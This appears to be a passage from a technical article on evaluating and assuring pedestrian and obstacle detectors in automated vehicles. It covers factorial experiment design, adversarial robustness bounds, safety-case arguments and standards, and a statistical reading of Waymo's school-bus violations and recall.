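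*Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) uses three training runs per setting and sets a sensible minimum, drawing conclusions only from differences of at least twice the standard error, which is 0.15 points of average precision in this case. A team can set a minimum for differences in misses the same way. If the team plans to install the best of several runs, it has to pick that run on the tuning set, because picking it on the test set would make the result look better than it is.

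### Separating the two remedies

A team can separate the effects of a confidence loss and selected data by comparing models trained with neither, with each alone, and with both. The figures below are hypothetical and show the number of silent failures per 10,000 encounters.

| | Random data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 120 | 100 |
| Confidence loss | 105 | 95 |

The confidence loss prevents 15 failures with random data but only 5 with selected data. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

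$$(95 - 100) - (105 - 120) = 10$$

If the remedies worked independently, the last cell would be 85. It is 95 because they partly prevent the same failures. A team that saw only the drop from 120 to 95 might credit much of it to the confidence loss, although selected data alone would have reduced the number to 100.

All four versions need the same number of labelled objects and the same rule for setting the threshold. In active learning, a model trained with a confidence loss would select different images from the ordinary model because its uncertainties are different. The cleanest design is to select the images once, with the ordinary model, and use them for both versions. Letting each model select its own images would instead test how well the complete procedures work.

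The interaction is harder to measure than either effect because it combines the random variation of all four cells. If the number of failures has a standard deviation of 5 across seeds, three runs per cell give the interaction a standard error of 5.8, so an interaction of 10 failures could still be due to chance. Five runs per cell, or 20 in total, reduce the standard error to 4.5.

No published study appears to have run this design on a vehicle's perception model, using an adversarial confidence loss and selected labelled data and measuring failures. In the closest study, *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to reject unfamiliar images. The two factors were a worst-case search around the unfamiliar training images, similar to ACET's, and how those images were chosen. In each round, they drew 400,000 web pictures, ranked them from most to least familiar according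 to the current model, skipped the first 50,000 because some showed familiar objects, and trained on the next 100,000.

Chen and colleagues ran three of the four versions. SOFL, an earlier method in their comparison, can stand in for the fourth because it uses random unfamiliar images and no search. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10. For the "worst corruption" column, they applied common kinds of image damage to make 75 versions of each unfamiliar image and kept the one the model scored as most familiar.

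| Training | Unaltered | Worst corruption | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, no search (SOFL) | 2.8% | 62.1% | 100.0% |
| Random images, search | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| Selected images, no search | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| Selected images, search | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% |

Selection alone doesn't help against adversarial noise, but it lowers the failure rate by another 24 points once training includes the search, so the two remedies reinforce each other. Against corruption, their effects overlap. Selection alone lowers the failure rate by 31 points and the search alone by 20, but together they lower it by only 37. On unaltered images, the gain is small and nearly all of it comes from selection. Whether the remedies reinforce each other or overlap therefore depends on the test, and a team can't infer it from someone else's experiment.

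These results don't settle the question for vehicles. The selected images are unlabelled outliers, whereas data selection for a detector mostly means choosing labelled road scenes. The loss trains the model to use an extra "unfamiliar" class rather than to assign equal probabilities. The model in the borrowed fourth cell may also have been trained differently from the others.

*Critic Loss for Image Classification* (Rappazzo, Ferber and Gomes, 2024) comes close in another way. Rappazzo and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to predict whether a classifier is right. They use the critic to provide an extra loss and to select images for labelling, and they test each use alone and both together. Here the selected images are labelled, but the loss isn't aimed at unfamiliar inputs, and the paper measures accuracy and calibration on small images.

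### Adversarial noise as a bound on failures

Because ordinary testing needs so many encounters, some researchers instead search for small changes that make a model fail. They treat the resulting failure rate as a pessimistic limit on what could happen in use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes a 2023 survey that took this approach. The survey combined eight attacks with a range of defences, such as adding noise to the training images or rounding the model's outputs. It tested them on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with CIFAR-10 images, and on a smaller network with handwritten digits.

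Every configuration fell far short of the safety-critical standard the survey used, which allows one life-threatening failure per billion seconds (about 32 years). Under attack, the CIFAR-10 models failed roughly 100 times per second. No defence helped against all the attacks, and the defences generally reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

The verdict is a sound rejection of any claim that these models tolerate small disturbances, because one harmful change disproves such a claim and the attacks found many. The figure of 100 failures per second is much less informative because it divides the number of errors by the computer's processing time. A faster computer makes the same model look more dangerous, and a defence can seem to help just by slowing the model down. The survey notes both effects. Driving time or the number of encounters would be a better denominator, since a car's camera delivers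 frames at a fixed rate. The errors are also wrong labels on small pictures of things like frogs and ships, not dangerous actions by a vehicle.

An attack doesn't provide a strict upper limit either. For a fixed set of images and permitted changes,

$$P(\text{ordinary noise causes a failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{some permitted change causes a failure}) \;\ge\; P(\text{the attack finds a failure})$$

The middle term is the true worst case. It is an upper limit on the ordinary failure rate only if ordinary noise stays within the permitted changes, but fog and unfamiliar vehicles fall outside them. The attack measures the term on the right, which can be lower than the middle term because its search may miss harmful changes. Each attack in the survey started from only 100 images. Even if one had found no failures, the rule of three would still have given an upper limit of about 3% on its success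 rate for similar images.

The worst-case failure rate can be far higher than the ordinary rate. In Chen and colleagues' corruption test, a classifier trained with outlier exposure accepted 3.7% of unaltered unfamiliar images, but for 56% of the images it accepted at least one of the 75 damaged versions. If each version had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, at least one version would be accepted for 53% of images. A high worst-case rate can therefore occur even when failures are rare in ordinary use, so a team that runs such a test should report the average rate over all versions as well as the worst-case rate.

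Attack results are better for ranking models than for estimating road safety. Meyers moves toward this use later in the thesis, with a measure that predicts failure under attack so that developers can reject vulnerable designs early. A design that passes still needs the test on independent encounters.

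## From test results to deployed systems

A good test can show that a retrained detector misses fewer pedestrians than the old one, but not that a car using it is safe enough, because that also depends on the tracker, the planner, the fallback and the roads the car uses. Engineers connect test results to the car's safety in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

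A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Every step relies on assumptions, and reviewers look for defeaters that would invalidate it. Salay and colleagues criticize earlier safety cases for leaving out the steps that connect claims about the vehicle to claims about its components. One template includes a sample claim that a car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them, but it doesn't show how many crashes the failures in the other 13% would cause. In their own template, each claim must follow from the ones below it by logic or arithmetic, as in the earlier calculation with the tracker. They allow generalisation from a sample only at the lowest level, where test results are used as evidence.

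### The pedestrian-recognition argument

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, apply this kind of reasoning to a pedestrian detector. They write the safety requirement as a contract. For every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$, the output of the model $M$ has to satisfy the guarantees $G$:

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

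One assumption is that street furniture or a pushchair may hide part of a pedestrian. The guarantees set how small or hidden a pedestrian can be before the model may miss them, and they limit missed detections, false detections and position errors. No team can check every possible image, so the claim in the safety case is that the model meets its guarantees with at least a stated probability.

Burton and colleagues identify six points where this argument needs further support. The table lists them, along with doubts raised by the experiments on the two remedies.

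| What the team has to justify | Doubt about a confidence loss | Doubt about data selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) and other components hold | The fallback may react too late | The fleet may move to a city with different road users |
| 2. Meeting the performance targets is enough for vehicle safety | The targets may ignore objects without a box | The targets may ignore long runs of misses |
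| 3. The training process suits the task | The loss may lower confidence in distant pedestrians | Extra rare scenes may harm performance on common ones |
| 4. The training data are sufficient | The outlier images may not resemble objects on the road | The selection rule may overlook objects the model never detects |
| 5. The test data are sufficient | The unfamiliar test images may be too easy | The selection rule may also have chosen the test data |
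| 6. The measurements support the claim | FPR95 may improve without fewer silent failures | mAP may rise without fewer misses |

The confidence loss falls under the third point and data selection falls under the fourth, so a supplier who documents only the loss function or the selection rule leaves most of the argument unsupported.

Burton and colleagues trained a small network on street images of pedestrians and identified ten internal features that mostly responded to the lower body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images. Each feature responded strongly to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases before masking, but in only 5% to 25% afterwards. A test set might contain many "occluded pedestrians" whose legs are visible, and a good score on it would be weak evidence of how well a model detects people standing behind parked cars.

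The experiment measures the network's internal activity, not its missed detections. A feature that responds to legs naturally becomes less active when the legs are hidden, but in one published example the detector still finds a woman whose lower half is covered. The result identifies a possible weakness but doesn't prove that the detector has it. A data selection team could use the result to choose recordings by which part of the body is hidden, then measure the miss rate for each part.

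Burton and colleagues also examine methods that prove a network's output is stable in a region around a particular image. The proof holds within that region, but the overall result depends on which images the team started from, and it is unclear how that result relates to performance on the road. The same doubts apply to the guarantee from GOOD, the training method that limits confidence around unfamiliar images.

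### The causal model of assurance

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) extends this approach with a chain of causes similar to the one in ISO 21448. A limitation in the training data or the network's design leaves the model with an insufficiency, and certain inputs turn it into a wrong output. The output becomes a safety failure only if later processing doesn't compensate for it. He sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

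1. Direct measurements of the whole system's failure rate.
2. Tests of specific weaknesses in the model, such as runs of consecutive errors or sensitivity to small changes in the image.
3. Measures that work during operation, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or comparing the camera with radar, and the share of errors they catch.
4. Measures taken during design, including criteria for training data and changes to the model.

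Both remedies belong to the fourth category. Burton requires evidence from the first two categories to show whether a design measure worked, so using ACET or active learning is not by itself evidence of safety. A confidence loss also needs evidence from the third category that the fallback works.

His example for pedestrian recognition gives each weakness its own remedy and metric. He lists a balanced training set, checked by its coverage of the ODD, for a model that generalises poorly, and adversarial training for misses caused by small image changes. He lists temperature scaling for unreliable confidence values, but it doesn't fix overconfidence far from the training data. He lists no design measure for false detections caused by a shift in the input distribution, only run-time detection of unfamiliar inputs. A confidence loss could fill that gap, but a team would have to supply its own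 evidence.

The 2022 example also improves on the 2019 contract, which limited errors per frame, by requiring the car to detect each pedestrian within a sequence of images. It therefore accounts for consecutive misses, which a tracker may be unable to compensate for. Burton also warns that there may be no effective run-time measure for some misses, in which case training must do more to prevent them.

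For errors that the model does flag, the quality of the fallback limits the benefit. If the model flags a share $q$ of its errors and the fallback handles a share $r$ of those correctly, the share that gets through is

$$1 - q\,r$$

Suppose the fallback handles 80% of flagged errors. If the model flags half of its errors, 60 out of every 100 go unhandled. If a confidence loss raises the flagged share to 90%, 28 go unhandled. Unflagged errors have fallen by 80%, from 50 to 10, but unhandled errors have fallen by only 53%. Of the remaining 28, 18 are flagged errors that the fallback fails to handle, so further work on the confidence loss would prevent few additional failures.

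### Defensible claims and overclaims

The defensible claims below use hypothetical figures. Each assumes that the team set aside the test recordings before training and compared both models on the same encounters.

| Remedy | Defensible claim | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | "On city roads by day, at up to 50 km/h, the new detector neither reported nor flagged 240 of 4,000 unfamiliar obstacles in time to brake, compared with 310 for the old one. The 95% interval for the reduction is 43 to 97. Needless fallbacks did not exceed the agreed limit." | "The detector knows when it doesn't know, so unfamiliar objects can no longer cause a crash." |
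| Data selection | "On unlit roads at up to 50 km/h, the new detector missed 105 of 5,000 pedestrians, compared with 150 for the old one. The 95% interval for the reduction is 26 to 64. False alarms and misses in each listed subgroup stayed within the agreed limits." | "We trained on all the rare cases in our operating area, so the detector is safe at night." |

The first defensible claim would not hold if the 4,000 obstacles were mostly copies of a few objects, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. It also counts a flag as a success, so the safety case needs a separate claim that the vehicle brakes when it receives one. The second would not hold if the test data came from the same drives as the new training data. Neither claim establishes that the remaining 240 or 105 failures are acceptable. That depends on how often such encounters occur and how many would end in a crash.

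A single silent failure on an unfamiliar object would refute the first overclaim. The deeper problem with the second is that nobody can list all the rare cases in an operating area, and training on a case doesn't guarantee that the model learned to handle it.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with validation targets, which are measurable results used as evidence that the system meets the criterion. If the criterion is fewer than one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, one validation target could be 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Burton explains that developers can refine these targets and assign parts of them to subsystems such as perception. The standard allows some errors to remain, but the developer must justify the permitted rate and show that the system stays below it.

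Burton writes the criterion as a minimum probability $AC$ that the system meets its guarantees:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of input $i$ in the ODD. Nobody knows $P(i)$ exactly for public roads, so any measured residual failure rate is an estimate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and deals more directly with training data. It treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle, which includes safety requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A team that uses active learning would therefore have to explain what the selected data were meant to achieve, check that they achieved it, and update the dataset as conditions change. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must review within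 three years. ISO 21448 is under revision, but the 2022 edition still applies. Neither document requires a particular loss function or selection rule.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

Waymo's difficulties with school buses show that a system can still fail after its developer has validated a fix and installed it on every car. They aren't evidence for or against adversarial confidence losses or training data selection, because Waymo hasn't published how it trained the software involved.

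All US states require traffic in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026), but the rules for wider roads vary. The driving software therefore has to recognise the bus and its signals, apply the local rule and keep the car stopped until the signals turn off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that its software includes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the release, some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It installed a fix on all affected cars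 between 5 and 17 November, after what it describes as successful validation, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Its letter in NHTSA's files dates five to after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that certain software updates were in place. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* dates the same five to after 17 November, which would make them much stronger evidence that the fix didn't work. The letter doesn't support the later date, and some of the cars may not yet have had the new software.

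School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving during the morning and afternoon hours when school buses run. In the causal model, this would restrict the operating conditions, which is the usual step when the evidence for safe operation is too weak. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service.

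In early December, the district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars to collect data. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that they jointly collected "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). It also reported "material improvement" since its software update. Recording several kinds of bus is a sensible way to fill gaps in coverage, but Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it used the recordings for training, testing or both. A parking lot also lacks the traffic, parked cars and distances of a real street.

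Education Week reports another incident on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove past a bus with its stop arm extended as a child prepared to cross the street to board it. There were two more on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents in total.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

A preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the first January incident. Just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on an undivided Austin road with two lanes in each direction, its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

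The car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash.

Until the worker answered, this was the kind of flagged failure a confidence loss is meant to produce. The car flagged its uncertainty, stayed where it was and requested help, but the worker gave the wrong answer. A benchmark that counted flagged inputs would have scored the event as a success. The fallback's error rate therefore needs to be measured separately, on the questions cars actually send and with the images and time workers actually have.

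The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered "No". The prompt suggests that the software was uncertain about the signals, but the public account doesn't show which part of the system triggered the prompt, or whether the system would have sent the same one at any school bus.

The best-documented incidents have different explanations. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car drove around a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA reports that the car first stopped, then passed close to students who were getting off.

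| Incident | Reported explanation | What the remedies might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, autumn 2025 | Waymo said the car couldn't see the lights or stop sign | More training examples of partly visible buses might have helped |
| Behaviour covered by the recall | The software calculated that the car was blocking the bus | Probably nothing, since the car had already responded to the bus |
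| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave the wrong answer | Better recognition of the signals might have made the question unnecessary; a confidence loss could at best have prompted the same question |

From outside, all three cases look like perception failures, because a car drove past a bus whose signals were on. Adding thousands of bus images to the training set might improve the detector without changing the second or third case. Similarly, the recall fix may have corrected the behaviour described in the recall report without supporting the broader claim that Waymo cars remain stopped for school buses.

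### What the incident counts can show

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

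The available counts cover different things:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations | Those that Waymo linked to the recalled behaviour, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA |
| 19 violations | Austin, from the start of the school year to about 20 November 2025 | NHTSA |
| 24 violations | Austin, to mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
| 6 violations | Atlanta public schools | Claims Journal |

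Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's own total is confidential. Without the total, even the statement that most incidents came after the fix is difficult to interpret, because the periods before and after it differ so much in length. The installation ended eight weeks after the first known case and more than 50 weeks before the query. If NHTSA had identified 100 incidents, 40 before the installation ended and 60 after, the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to about 1.2, even though most incidents came after the fix.

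The evidence of improvement in Austin is just as sensitive to the choice of denominator, in this case the number of weeks counted. The district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, and five more in the following eight weeks or so. Over eight full weeks, the old rate would bring 12 violations on average, and five or fewer would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, which would suggest a real improvement. But those weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter break. If school buses ran in only five of them, the old rate would bring 7.5 violations on average, and five or fewer would occur about 24% of the time, so the drop would be weak evidence of improvement. Both calculations assume that the incidents were independent and that the number of Waymo cars near school buses stayed the same.

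A true rate requires the number of encounters with stopped school buses, which isn't public. Mileage is the available substitute, but it includes nights, weekends and streets without school buses. NHTSA's opening document from October 2025 gives about two million miles a week for Waymo's driverless system. The fleet has also grown. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), the 2,895 vehicles in the query are nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, which implies a total of about 3,900. More cars could produce more incidents even if each encounter had become safer.

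Waymo now says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March 2026. This doesn't contradict NHTSA, because most of the later incidents may have happened between November and March. The lack of citations may also be substantial evidence of progress, since the 12 in the recall report came within about seven weeks, and at that pace several months of school traffic would have produced many more. But citations depend on cameras, on school districts that pursue violations, and on where the cars drive. To confirm that progress, Waymo would have to show that these hadn't changed, or publish its own count of encounters and violations.

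Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, but that figure doesn't show how often drivers who meet a stopped bus fail to stop. Waymo also told Fox 7 Austin that it has 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human benchmarks, but a car can have an excellent injury record overall and still handle school buses badly.
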